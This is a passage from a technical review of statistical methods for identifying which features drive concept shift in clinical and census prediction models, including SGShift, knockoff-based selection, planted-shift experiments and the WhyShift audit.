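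R's coefficient is −1.02 at λ = 0.05 and −1.30 at λ = 0.02, and it approaches −1.5 only as λ approaches zero. The penalized fit therefore selects the right feature but makes its correction too small. At λ = 0.02, the calibration error falls from 0.168 to 0.02, compared with 0.052 for the best Platt map. Refitting R's coefficient without a penalty would remove the remaining error.

With few labels, λ cannot be that small. With 100 labelled target patients, C's average has a standard deviation of about 0.033 from chance alone, so a penalty of 0.02 would often select C. With 10,000 patients, the standard deviation is 0.003. A clean list of features requires a larger penalty than a good correction does. For prediction, Lyu and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation on target loss. To name features, they vary λ and rank the features, or use a rule of thumb to estimate the share of false selections.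 For instance, if 30 features are all unshifted and λ is twice the standard deviation of the noise, about 1.4 of them will be selected by chance. If the method selects six features, the estimated share of false selections is 23%. The rule treats the features as uncorrelated, so Lyu and colleagues call it a heuristic.

The published equation has no intercept, although Lyu and colleagues refer to one when they explain an experiment. The correction needs an intercept when features are standardised, because −1.5R becomes a constant −0.75 plus or minus 0.75, depending on referral. Leaving it out can also make unchanged features appear to have shifted. If every patient's log-odds fall by 1, as under label shift, an intercept absorbs the whole change and the list of shifted features is empty. Without an intercept, R would enter the correction at any λ below 0.060, although its relationship with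 the outcome has not changed on the log-odds scale.

In the earlier example, where the target model gives everyone the average risk, subtraction made chronic illness look like a shifted feature. With the same data and a large enough penalty, SGShift returns no correction, so it would miss the change in referral but would not wrongly identify chronic illness as shifted.

### How accurate the estimated correction is

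Lyu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

‖δ̂ − δ*‖² ≤ a log K / n_T

The left side is the sum of squared errors over all coefficients, δ* is the true correction, and a is its number of nonzero coefficients. The proof follows the usual one for the lasso (regression with an L1 penalty). If λ is at least twice the largest chance fluctuation in the averages described above, the absolute errors on the coefficients whose true value is zero add up to at most three times the total for the other coefficients. If the loss also curves upwards in every direction that satisfies this bound, any error increases the loss, which limits how far δ̂ can be from δ*.

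The result requires an exactly correct equation for the correction, features without very heavy tails, enough variation among them to tell their effects apart, and a penalty of order √(log K / n_T). The source relationship can be arbitrarily complicated, because only the difference has to be simple. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidate features. Going from 30 to 1,000 roughly doubles it, as does doubling the number of shifted features or halving the number of target labels. Since the constant is unknown, the bound describes how the error scales but can't be used to calculate how many labels a hospital should collect.

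Even when the total error is small, the estimate can include tiny coefficients for features that have not shifted or omit small ones for features that have. Lyu and colleagues therefore do not claim to recover the feature set exactly.

### SGShift-A: flaws the source model always had

The offset is the source model's prediction, which need not equal the true source risk. SGShift therefore estimates

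g(μ_T(x)) − h_S(x) = Δ_g(x) + [g(μ_S(x)) − h_S(x)]

The bracketed term is the old model's error. Suppose the first hospital's model gave chronic illness (C) a coefficient of 0.5 when the right value was 1. The correction at the second hospital is then −1.5R + 0.5C, and SGShift wrongly reports C as shifted. More target labels would only make this mistake more certain.

SGShift-A, where A stands for absorption, addresses the problem by fitting two corrections at once. A shared correction, ω, applies in both domains, and δ applies only in the target. It minimises

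½ × source loss at (h_S + φ·ω) + ½ × target loss at (h_S + φ·(ω + δ)) + λ_ω Σ|ω_k| + λ_δ Σ|δ_k|

with λ_ω smaller than λ_δ. The 0.5 missing from C's coefficient improves the fit at both hospitals, so it goes into ω. The change in R would damage the fit at the first hospital, so it goes mostly into δ.

Part of a genuine shift still ends up in ω, even when the source model is accurate. Suppose λ_δ = 0.02 and λ_ω = 0.01. Moving a little of R's coefficient from δ to ω lowers the total penalty, and at first it barely raises the source loss, because the source model already minimizes that loss. With unlimited data, R's coefficient is −0.18 in ω and −0.93 in δ, and R is still the only feature named. The part in ω shrinks as the penalties do, so it matters most for small samples and weak shifts. Lyu and colleagues found similar behaviour for ratios of λ_ω to λ_δ between 0.1 and 0.9. Their error bound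 for SGShift-A resembles the one above, but the penalties must now be set for the smaller of the two samples.

ω can capture only flaws that the basis can express and that look alike in both domains. If the old model missed a curve in the effect of age, the best straight-line correction depends on the patients' ages, so a hospital with older patients would need a different one. SGShift-A would assign the difference to δ even though P(Y|X) had not changed. ω also cannot learn how wrong the old prediction is for kinds of patients that were absent from the source.

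### Knockoffs

SGShift-K uses knockoffs to limit the number of features that enter the correction by chance. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, developed the version it adapts. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that serves as its control. The copies must satisfy two conditions:

- Swapping any set of features with their own copies leaves the joint distribution of all originals and copies the same.
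- Given the originals, the copies carry no information about the label. Generating them without looking at the labels ensures this.

R and C are independent and each present in half of the patients, so a fresh coin toss for each patient and feature gives a valid copy. When features are correlated, each copy must have the same correlation with the other features as its original has. For normally distributed features, one can draw the copies from a normal distribution whose covariances meet this requirement. One can choose only how closely each feature resembles its own copy, and strong correlation between features leaves little choice. Referral and ambulance transfer, in the earlier example, have a correlation of 0.9. If two normal features have that correlation and the method treats them alike, each must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own copy, and beating such a similar copy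 takes many labels. For body temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, each copy would have to be identical to its original, so neither column could ever beat its copy.

The method requires knowing the distribution of the features, but not the distribution of the label given the features. Candès and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge. The method suits a new hospital, which usually has many patient records but few recorded outcomes. In practice, the feature distribution is an estimate.

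SGShift-K adds the copies to the correction and fits 2K coefficients to the labelled target cases. For each feature it computes

W_k = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|

(An alternative compares the largest λ at which each of the two enters the correction.) A large positive W_k is evidence that the feature belongs in the correction. If the feature does not belong there, the original and the copy should be equally likely to win, so the sign of W_k is a coin toss. The number of features with W_k ≤ −t then estimates how many undeserving features have W_k ≥ t. For a target false discovery rate q, the method takes the smallest threshold T such that

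(1 + number of features with W_k ≤ −T) / (number of features with W_k ≥ T) ≤ q

and selects the features with W_k ≥ T. Suppose ten features have the values 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, and q is 20%. At T = 0.8 the ratio is 1/6, which is low enough. At 0.6 it is 2/6, and it stays above 20% for every lower threshold, so the method selects the first six.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the ratio is always at least one over the number of features selected, so at q = 10% the method selects either no features or at least ten. This is a problem for sparse shifts. In the two-hospital example, the method could never select referral alone, however many patients the hospital recorded. Ranking the features by W_k avoids this but loses the guarantee.

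### The symmetry that SGShift-K assumes

Candès and colleagues prove the coin-toss property for any feature that is independent of the label once the other features are known. SGShift-K needs the property for any feature whose correction is zero, but such a feature may still help predict the label. Chronic illness, for example, has a correction of zero but strongly predicts a long stay at both hospitals. Swapping it with its copy would change the relationship between the features and the outcome, so the proof does not cover it.

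The offset does not repair this, even though it already accounts for the old effect of chronic illness. It uses the original C and not the copy, so the two are not interchangeable in relation to it. An interchangeable copy would have to match C given both referral and the old score. In this example, referral and the old score determine C completely, so the only such copy is C itself.

Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes the coin-toss property for features with zero correction. Elsewhere they say the property follows from how the knockoffs are built, which is too strong a claim. The asymmetry may well be small in most data, since after a correct adjustment neither C nor its copy predicts the remaining error, but experiments have to confirm that it is small.

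SGShift-K also lacks the shared correction of SGShift-A. If the source model was always wrong about chronic illness, the correction for C is nonzero, so selecting C counts as a true discovery. Knockoffs limit the selection of features by chance, but they don't correct for a poor source model.

### Combining repeated runs

Because the copies are random, two runs on the same data can select different features. In *Derandomized knockoffs*, Ren and Barber (2022) ran ordinary knockoffs 50 times on data covering 1,840 HIV samples and 219 mutations that might make the virus resistant to a drug. A substantial number of mutations were selected in some runs but not others. SGShift-K therefore repeats the whole procedure and combines the results in one of two ways.

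The simpler one keeps every feature selected in at least a fraction π of B runs. If each run selects a given unshifted feature with probability at most α, and the runs are independent, Lyu and colleagues show that the expected number of false selections is at most

(number of unshifted features) × exp(−2B(π − α)²)

For 30 unshifted features, 50 runs, α = 0.1 and π = 0.5, this is about 0.000003. That number is implausibly small because of the independence assumption. All the runs use the same patients and outcomes. Suppose that an unshifted feature lines up with the outcomes by chance in one dataset out of ten, and that every run selects it in that dataset and no run selects it in the other nine. Its chance of selection in any one run is 0.1, as the theorem requires, but its chance of passing the 50% threshold is also 0.1, however many runs there are. Thirty such features would give three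 expected false selections. The proof treats the runs as independent given the data, so the bound α would have to hold for every dataset, including those where the feature lines up with the outcomes by chance.

The other way uses e-values and does not need independent runs. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if a hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against that hypothesis. Ren and Barber use a slightly relaxed version. With p features, a feature's value in one run is zero if the run does not select it, and otherwise

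e = p / (1 + number of features with W_k ≤ −T)

Selected features therefore get smaller values in a run where many copies beat their originals. The procedure averages each feature's values over the runs. It then finds the largest k for which at least k features average p/(αk) or more, and selects those features.

To see why this controls the false discovery rate, suppose the procedure selects k features. Each has e ≥ p/(αk), so 1/k ≤ αe/p. Each falsely selected feature adds 1/k to the share of false selections, so that share is at most α/p times the sum of the e-values of all unshifted features. The coin-toss property keeps the expected sum at or below p, so the expected share is at most α. Averaging e-values over runs doesn't change their expected sum, whether or not the runs are independent. In the HIV data, averaging over 100 sets of copies meant that nearly every mutation was selected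 either almost always or almost never. In simulations, averaging reduced power somewhat when signals were weak.

An average e-value can't exceed p, so this procedure also selects either no features or at least 1/α features. Its guarantee could therefore cover the six genes that SGShift-K selected in a lupus study only if the target α were 17% or higher.

### Corrections that are curved, combined or dense

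With the default basis, SGShift can only add a straight-line effect for each feature. It selects nothing in the earlier example, where risk goes from 0.5 to 0.7 when two features agree and to 0.3 when they differ. Tests of one feature at a time miss this change for the same reason. SGShift can also miss a change that raises risk for both the youngest and oldest patients.

Adding products of features to the basis solves the first problem. If the features are coded as −1 and 1, their product gets a coefficient of 0.85, which is the log-odds of 0.7, and SGShift attributes the term to both features. The hospital cost data that Lyu and colleagues use have 64 features. Including all products of two or three of them would give 43,744 terms, but would make the factor log K in the error bound only about 2.6 times larger. However, products of the same features are often strongly correlated, and the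 bound holds only if the data vary enough to separate them. In the knockoff version, a product of features also has no copy of its own, so the comparison has to be made for each original feature, with all of its terms grouped together.

Exact cancellation, as in the example, is rare. If two features interact and their values are unbalanced, each usually gets a nonzero coefficient in a straight-line correction. Lyu and colleagues found that SGShift-K still ranked such features well without product terms. The coefficients then describe the best straight-line approximation for the target's patients. A third feature that happens to correlate with the missing curve or product can enter the correction in place of the features responsible for the shift.

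The method is also harder to justify for dense shifts, in which most features change their effect. The number a in the error bound then approaches K, and no short list of features is correct. A large penalty will still produce a short list, made up of the features with the largest changes. Lyu and colleagues tested shifts in more than 60% of the features and suggest that SGShift then works as a regularised ranking. That is a reasonable use, but the omitted features may have changed too, and the length of the list mainly reflects λ.

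### Older relatives

Statisticians in clinical prediction also repair old models with a few new outcomes, which they call updating. They may change only the intercept, change both the intercept and slope, or go further and re-estimate the coefficients of individual predictors. Steyerberg and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, compared such updates for models predicting death after a heart attack, using samples of 200 to 10,000 patients. They preferred the modest updates, and advised re-estimating individual coefficients only with fairly large samples and with shrinkage towards the recalibrated values. SGShift does something similar for models that have no coefficients to re-estimate, using a penalty to select which features to change.

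Two estimators for linear regression are even closer to SGShift. The data-shared lasso of Gross and Tibshirani (2016) models each group's coefficients as a shared vector plus a group-specific deviation, with an L1 penalty on both. SGShift-A has this structure, with the old model's prediction as a starting point. Trans-Lasso, which Li, Cai and Li (2022) introduced in *Transfer learning for high-dimensional linear regression*, first estimates coefficients mainly from related datasets and then fits a sparse difference to the target data. The basic SGShift is essentially that second step, with any predictive model in place of the first. Trans-Lasso uses the difference to improve its estimates in the target, whereas Lyu and colleagues treat the difference's nonzero entries as the finding.

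The clinical approach includes a calibration slope, which rescales all of a model's effects at once, and SGShift has no equivalent. Suppose that every effect at the second hospital is half as strong, so that the log-odds are −1 + R + 0.5C instead of −2 + 2R + C. A calibration slope of 0.5 describes the whole change. SGShift needs the correction 1 − R − 0.5C, and for a model with fifty predictors it would need fifty terms. An overfitted source model produces much the same pattern without any shift. An analyst can guard against both problems by recalibrating the intercept and slope first and using the recalibrated score as the offset. The features in the correction are then those whose effects changed by more or less than the rest.

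## Experiments with planted shifts: how often the right features are found

In real data, nobody knows which features are behind a shift. If a method selects a feature such as referral, an analyst can judge whether that is plausible, but plausible explanations are easy to find afterwards and don't show which features the method missed. Researchers therefore plant shifts by changing the relationship between chosen features and the label, then check whether a method finds those features.

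The simplest way to plant a concept shift is to replace labels and leave the features alone. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) does this with product-ranking data from the online retailer Trendyol. It uses two artificial labels that depend on visual and textual similarity, and the planted drift changes an expected 10.3% of labels at its strongest and about 0.5% at its weakest. Each row keeps its features, so any signal must come from P(Y|X). However, the experiment tests only whether a monitor detects the change, which it can do without identifying the features behind it.

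### The SGShift experiments

For the largest test of naming, Lyu and colleagues used three health datasets, each with a natural division into two domains:

- Diabetes: 33 features and a readmission label, with 49,213 non-emergency admissions as the source and 24,402 emergency admissions as the target.
- COVID-19: 30 features and a hospitalisation label, with 11,268 patients diagnosed before 2022 as the source and 2,219 diagnosed in January 2022 as the target.
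- SUPPORT2: 64 features of critically ill patients and the logarithm of their hospital costs, with 5,453 survivors as the source and 1,817 patients who died in hospital as the target.

They kept the patients' features and replaced the outcomes in four steps.

1. Fit a model, the generator, to the real outcomes in the source.
2. Relabel the source patients with the generator.
3. Choose some features at random, add a shift that depends on them to the generator's log-odds (or to its predicted cost), and label the target patients with the result.
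4. Train a second model, the base model, on the relabelled source patients. This plays the part of the old model that now fails.

The generator and the base model can each be a decision tree, a logistic or linear regression, gradient boosting or a support-vector machine, which gives 16 pairings per dataset. The two models have the same type in four pairings ("matched") and different types in the other twelve, as they would if the old model had the wrong form. The design preserves the correlations between real features and the real differences between the two groups of patients, so a method has to separate the planted concept shift from genuine covariate shift. Choosing the features for the planted shift at random also prevents anyone from picking easy ones.

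The experiments compared SGShift with three other methods, all with access to target labels. Diff takes one model from each domain and applies sparse regression to the difference between their predictions. Another method uses the WhyShift region finder and counts every feature in its tree as shifted. The method labelled SHAP ranks features by how much their SHAP values differ between the two models.

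The score is the AUC of each method's ranking of the features, with the shifted features as the positive cases. If three features out of 30 have shifted, an AUC of 0.90 means an average of 2.7 of the 27 unshifted features rank above each shifted one. In the table, the first number in each cell is for matched models and the second is for mismatched ones. Sparse shifts involve a small set of features, and dense shifts involve more than 60% of all features.

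| Shift and dataset | Diff | WhyShift | SHAP | SGShift | SGShift-A | SGShift-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, diabetes | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.86 |
| Sparse, COVID-19 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Sparse, SUPPORT2 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
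| Dense, diabetes | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Dense, COVID-19 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.93 |
| Dense, SUPPORT2 | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

SGShift-K, the knockoff version, comes first in all twelve comparisons, beating the best of the three baselines by 0.09 to 0.30. The two simpler versions lead less consistently, and the SHAP baseline beats both on the COVID-19 data with dense shifts.

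SGShift-A's extra correction for flaws in the old model also helps little when the models are mismatched and the shifts are sparse, which is where one would most expect it to help. It gains 0.02 on two datasets and loses 0.05 on the third. This is probably because its shared correction can only add linear effects, whereas a decision tree and a support-vector machine differ mostly in curved effects and interactions.

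Lyu and colleagues also give 95% confidence intervals, but those for the baselines are hard to trust. For Diff, WhyShift and SHAP, the interval widths in the sparse and dense results match to two decimals in all 18 cases. Separate experiments are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one set may be a copy of the other. The gaps between SGShift-K and the baselines are consistent enough across datasets that I don't expect corrected intervals to change the ranking at the top.

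### Fewer labels, more features, weaker signals

An experiment on SUPPORT2 varied the number of labelled target patients from 50 to 1,000. SGShift-K found over half of the shifted features with 100 patients and over 85% with 500. Results on the other two datasets were similar. These figures use a cutoff at which SGShift-K also wrongly lists 5% of the unshifted features. If six of the 64 features had shifted, the list from 100 patients would contain slightly more than three correct features and about three wrong ones. An analyst could not set this cutoff in practice, because doing so requires knowing which features shifted.

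To test other conditions, Lyu and colleagues also simulated the features, with 1,000 cases in each domain and a shift in 20% of the features. With 500 features, all versions of SGShift kept an AUC above 0.9 for matched models and above 0.8 for mismatched ones, while the baselines' performance fell sharply. When the correlation between neighbouring features varied from 0.1 to 0.9, the average AUC stayed above 0.8. But this correlation fades with distance. Even at the strongest setting, two features ten places apart have a correlation of only 0.35, so each feature has only a few close substitutes. A hospital's data might contain a much larger group, such as twenty overlapping measures of kidney function.

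The order within the SGShift family reverses when signals are weak. As the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 16 to 1, SGShift and SGShift-A stayed above 0.9, but SGShift-K lost power because the comparison between each feature and its synthetic copy (its knockoff) became noisier. SGShift-K still beat the baselines by more than 0.15. An analyst who expects a weak shift and only needs a ranking may do better without knockoffs.

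Lyu and colleagues planted shifts in combinations of SUPPORT2 features and tested how well the methods found the individual features involved. SGShift-K scored 0.92 with matched models and 0.89 with mismatched ones when its correction had no interaction terms, and 0.90 and 0.87 when it included all products of two or three features. The best baseline, SHAP, scored 0.80 and 0.78. The linear correction was therefore good enough for ranking features in this test, and adding interaction terms lowered the scores slightly.

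The last variation puts a small shift in every feature, as might happen if all the sensors at a new site had slightly different settings. A few features get a shift of size 3 and the rest get a background shift of 0.01 to 0.3. (The caption of the results describes the background as 0.01 to 0.3 times the true shift, which would make it three times larger.) SGShift-K's AUC stayed above 0.9, but this is an easy test because the true shifts are at least three times the background under either description. Clinical risk also rarely changes as much as a shift of 3 implies. For a yes/no label and a standardised feature, increasing the coefficient by 3 multiplies the odds by 20 for a patient one standard deviation above the mean.

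The difference in size seems a sufficient explanation. Lyu and colleagues suggest instead that the intercept absorbed the background shift. But if the background consists of small changes in the coefficients of standardised features, its effect averages roughly zero over the patients, so the intercept would have little to absorb.

### From a ranking to a list

Even with a good ranking, the analyst has to decide how many features to select. Lyu and colleagues repeated the main experiments using the e-value procedure to make this choice. The procedure aims to limit the false discovery rate. Power here is the share of the shifted features that it selects.

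| Shift and dataset | False discovery rate, matched | Power, matched | False discovery rate, mismatched | Power, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, COVID-19 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Sparse, diabetes | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Sparse, SUPPORT2 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Dense, COVID-19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Dense, diabetes | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Dense, SUPPORT2 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

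On the diabetes data with sparse shifts and mismatched models, the procedure found only 21% of the shifted features, although SGShift-K's ranking had an AUC of 0.86 in the same setting. The ranking usually placed shifted features above unshifted ones, but the evidence was too weak for the procedure to select most of the shifted ones.

Empty lists probably account for part of the low false discovery rates. An empty list counts as zero false discoveries, and the procedure returns an empty list whenever it cannot select at least 1/α features, where α is the target rate. If three-quarters of the diabetes runs had returned empty lists, an overall rate of 0.05 would mean that, on average, a fifth of the features on the remaining lists were wrong.

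Lyu and colleagues give neither the target rate for these runs nor the exact number of shifted features in the sparse setting, so it is unclear whether 0.15 exceeds the target. With a target of 10%, every non-empty list has at least ten features. If only five features had shifted, at least half of every non-empty list would be wrong. That is incompatible with the power of 0.92 and false discovery rate of 0.03 on SUPPORT2, so either the "small set" of shifted features was not very small, or the target was looser than 10%.

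The rate of 0.15 also needs a different baseline from the others, because a list chosen at random would be 40% wrong when 60% of the features have shifted. At a power of 0.83, a false discovery rate of 0.15 on SUPPORT2 means that the list wrongly includes about six of the roughly 26 features that had not shifted. This is much better than chance, but not every feature on the list deserves an expensive investigation.

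These results are especially important because the proof of SGShift-K's guarantee assumes a symmetry that its construction does not ensure. The low rates for sparse shifts are some evidence that the violation is usually small, at least for shifts like the planted ones.

### How far the design favours SGShift

The planted shift is added on the link scale, which is log-odds for a yes/no label. SGShift assumes exactly this form, but the WhyShift region finder uses differences in probability. In the two-hospital example, these differences depend on referral and slightly on chronic illness, so with perfect models of both hospitals, a two-level tree would split on referral and then on chronic illness. Both splits would be correct for probabilities, but the scoring would count chronic illness as an error.

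However, the choice of scale cannot explain the whole advantage. SUPPORT2 has a continuous outcome, for which the usual link leaves the prediction unchanged, so a shift added on the link scale is also added directly to the predicted outcome. SGShift-K's lead there is as large as on the other datasets, and WhyShift does no better than it does on them.

A second concern is the form of the baselines, all three of which Lyu and colleagues built or adapted. They built Diff themselves. Their SHAP baseline adapts a method that Mougan and colleagues designed for unlabelled target data. The third baseline adapts a tree that Liu and colleagues designed to describe regions, and turning it into a yes/no list of features discards any order among them. The AUC of an unordered list is the average of the share of shifted features found and the share of unshifted features left out. A method that names two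 of three shifted features and nothing else therefore scores 0.83, even if it would have ranked the third shifted feature next.

Some of the collapse at 500 features also comes from the settings. Lyu and colleagues limited decision trees to four levels of splits, so one tree can use at most 15 features and a pair at most 30. With 100 shifted features, at least 70 would have SHAP values of zero in both trees and would tie with the unshifted ones. Even if the other 30 were all correct and ranked first, the AUC would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. SGShift avoids this limit because its correction can use any feature, regardless of which ones the base model uses. This is an advantage, but few analysts with 500 features would try to diagnose a shift by comparing two trees this small.

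A more serious gap is that the experiments omit the baseline I would most want to see, a simple logistic regression fit to both domains with an interaction between the domain and each feature. Its interaction coefficients directly estimate changes in log-odds, and with an L1 penalty it would closely resemble the data-shared lasso. If it matched SGShift when the true relationship is roughly linear, the argument for using SGShift would depend on settings where the old model captures something that a regression cannot.

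Finally, the planted changes are all mathematical alterations to a fitted model. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) instead fits Bayesian networks to census and student data, then alters their conditional probabilities to represent events such as inflation, or more women taking jobs in science and engineering. It runs each scenario ten times. Such changes need not be additive on any scale. SGShift has not yet been tested on comparable changes, or on a change in how the hospital records a feature.

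### Planted shifts in the other papers

The simulations for SHIFT do include a regression with domain interactions for comparison. Singh and colleagues generated a yes/no label from four features, then changed the coefficient of X₁ from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of X₂ from 0.5 to 0.4. This lowered the old model's accuracy from 83.8% to 77.9%. The regression identified both features whose relationship with the label had changed. SHIFT, with a tolerance of five percentage points, identified only X₁, the one that mattered for accuracy in sizeable subgroups. By the scoring that Lyu and colleagues use, SHIFT would have missed one of the two correct features.

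In repeated simulations, SHIFT nearly always ruled out the three wrong single-feature explanations once it had 2,000 cases. It was less precise in identifying who was affected. In the test with a shift confined to one subgroup, the rule it learned had a reported accuracy of 73.7%, but the subgroup made up only 7.8% of the data. If accuracy means the share of all cases on the correct side of the rule, a rule that placed nobody in the subgroup would have scored 92.2%. The appendix also lists 2,000 cases per domain for this test, not the 8,000 in the main text. SHIFT's 56% detection rate looks rather better if the smaller figure is right.

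The simulation in which Feng and colleagues changed the coefficients of Z₁ and Z₂ had five features, and they also changed the coefficient of Z₃ from 0.25 to 0.1. They compared the hierarchical decomposition with four other methods, and no two methods ranked the features in the same order. The hierarchical decomposition put Z₁ first, the domain-interaction regression put Z₂ first, and a regression on the model's errors put Z₃ first. A decomposition from labour economics put Z₁ last.

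An AUC would miss much of this disagreement because it only measures whether shifted features rank above unshifted ones. Two methods that rank Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ first, but in different orders, would both score a perfect 1.0. Feng and colleagues instead revised the old model with the top one, two or three features from each method and found that the features chosen by their own method gave the best performance. This is a fair test because their goal is to explain lost accuracy. They also checked their 90% confidence intervals, whose actual coverage came close to 90% as the sample grew.

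Amoukou and colleagues ran the most experiments, but unlike the others, theirs test whether a method can identify the feature used to split a dataset. They compared entropic projection alignment with two versions of SEES on three tabular datasets, splitting each on one feature at a time, for instance at the median age. The source received one side of the split plus 10% of the other, and the target received the rest. This produced 292 shifts. None of the methods had target labels.

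For shifts that slightly reduced the model's error, entropic projection alignment found the splitting feature in 71% of cases, compared with 60% for continuous SEES and 29% for discrete SEES. In a second set of experiments, Amoukou and colleagues also resampled the data so that 20% of source cases and 50% of target cases were positive. Where this raised the error by about 15 to 21 percentage points, entropic projection alignment found the feature in 86% of cases, continuous SEES in 83% and discrete SEES in 23%. In those cases, the features chosen by continuous SEES correlated more strongly with the right ones than those chosen by entropic projection alignment did (0.82 against 0.73), so its wrong choices were probably more similar to the right feature.

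Neither set plants a shifted feature in the sense used here, so the correct list of shifted features is empty in both. The first set splits the data on a recorded feature, which leaves P(Y|X) unchanged and the contrast in log-odds at zero. The second resamples by label, which multiplies every case's odds by the same factor and makes the contrast constant. A detection rate of 86% shows that a method can find the feature whose distribution changed, so it is not comparable to SGShift-K's AUC of 0.99.

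The SGShift scores can be compared with one another and with those of its three baselines because all the methods were tested on the same data. Scores can also be compared within each of the other papers, but not between papers, because the planted changes, the information available and the definition of a correct answer differ. None of these comparisons is independent. Each comes from the team that proposed the leading method, and the papers on SHIFT and the hierarchical decomposition share four authors. The closest to an outside check is the test of SEES by Amoukou and colleagues, who used its original code but were promoting a rival method. No test described here compares SGShift, SHIFT and the hierarchical decomposition on the same data.

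## Audits of real datasets: how common concept shift is and how many features it involves

Researchers who plant a shift in an experiment choose how large it is and how many features it involves. To learn how often concept shift occurs and how many features it usually involves, they have to examine real domain changes. Most of the evidence on frequency comes from US census data.

### The WhyShift audit

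Liu and colleagues examined five tabular datasets. Three use answers to the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, moved house in the past year or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of road accidents and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. For each pair of domains, Liu and colleagues took the best XGBoost model from the source domain and used DISDE to divide its loss of accuracy between covariate shift and concept shift.

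They give two different headline figures in their 2023 paper, both for 169 pairs with accuracy drops of more than eight percentage points. In the introduction, they attribute 80% of these drops "primarily" to concept shift. In a later section, they report that concept shift accounts for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% in 70.2%. "Primarily" would normally mean more than half, so the 80% and the 87.2% seem to describe the same thing and disagree. Namkoong, a co-author, repeats the 80% in a later talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the same paper last revised in August 2025, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. It still calls concept shift the most prevalent kind in its abstract, but gives no percentage there. The 87.2% is the better figure to cite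 because it has a stated threshold.

The number of pairs is also doubtful. Each setting has one source and several possible targets: 50 for each of the three survey outcomes, 13 for accidents, three for taxi rides and three for later years of the insurance data. These add up to 169, so 169 appears to be the number of all natural pairs, including those with small drops, such as New York in 2010 and 2017 (6.4 points). The figure of 87.2% cannot be a share of 169 either, since 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 47, with 41 pairs above the first threshold and 33 above the second (94 and 141 also fit).

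If 47 is right, about 28% of the 169 pairs had a large drop, and concept shift was the main cause in nearly all of those. This is still striking, but the pairs are far from independent. For example, fifty of them have Mississippi as their source, so anything peculiar about Mississippi could affect all fifty.

Liu and colleagues selected seven pairs to show the range of cases. The last column gives the R² of a straight line that predicts a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, fitted to 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each.

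| Source and target | Outcome | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moved in the past year | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
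| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income over $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair artificially. They split the population at age 25, then drew 80% of the source from the younger group and 80% of the target from the older group. Everyone lives in California and age is one of the features, so P(Y|X) is the same in both samples and the correct share for concept shift is zero. The result is a useful check on DISDE, but it isn't evidence of how often covariate shift dominates in practice.

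Earlier studies, mostly of image classifiers, found a nearly linear relationship between source and target accuracy, so the model that did best in the source was also a good choice for the target. Here a line fits well in the two cases where covariate shift dominates and poorly in the other five, so source accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a model under strong concept shift. But the share of concept shift is only loosely related to the fit. The taxi pair has the largest share and also the best fit among those five. R² also depends on how much the models' source accuracies vary, which is unrelated to the type of shift.

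### What the concept-shift share includes

The share of lost accuracy that DISDE attributes to concept shift can include changes that don't involve any particular feature. In the income data, 41% of people in California earn over $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico. If this were a pure label shift, everyone's odds of a high income would be about six times lower in Puerto Rico. DISDE would attribute much of the lost accuracy to concept shift, even though changing the model's intercept would fully correct it.

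A uniform change like this would also distort the WhyShift region finder's results, because the finder compares probabilities. The college-educated people it identified probably have high predicted incomes, so it would flag them even if every group's log-odds had changed equally.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most of the concept shift in tables. A photograph usually contains almost all the information needed to label it, whereas a person's income depends on local economic and political conditions that the survey does not record. Their explanation is supported for at least one pair, California and Puerto Rico, where adding English proficiency to the features removed most of the accuracy drop. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation in a study of 7,650 pairs, but the two papers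 share authors, so this isn't independent support. If they are right, concept shift would be less common in tables that recorded more about the same people.

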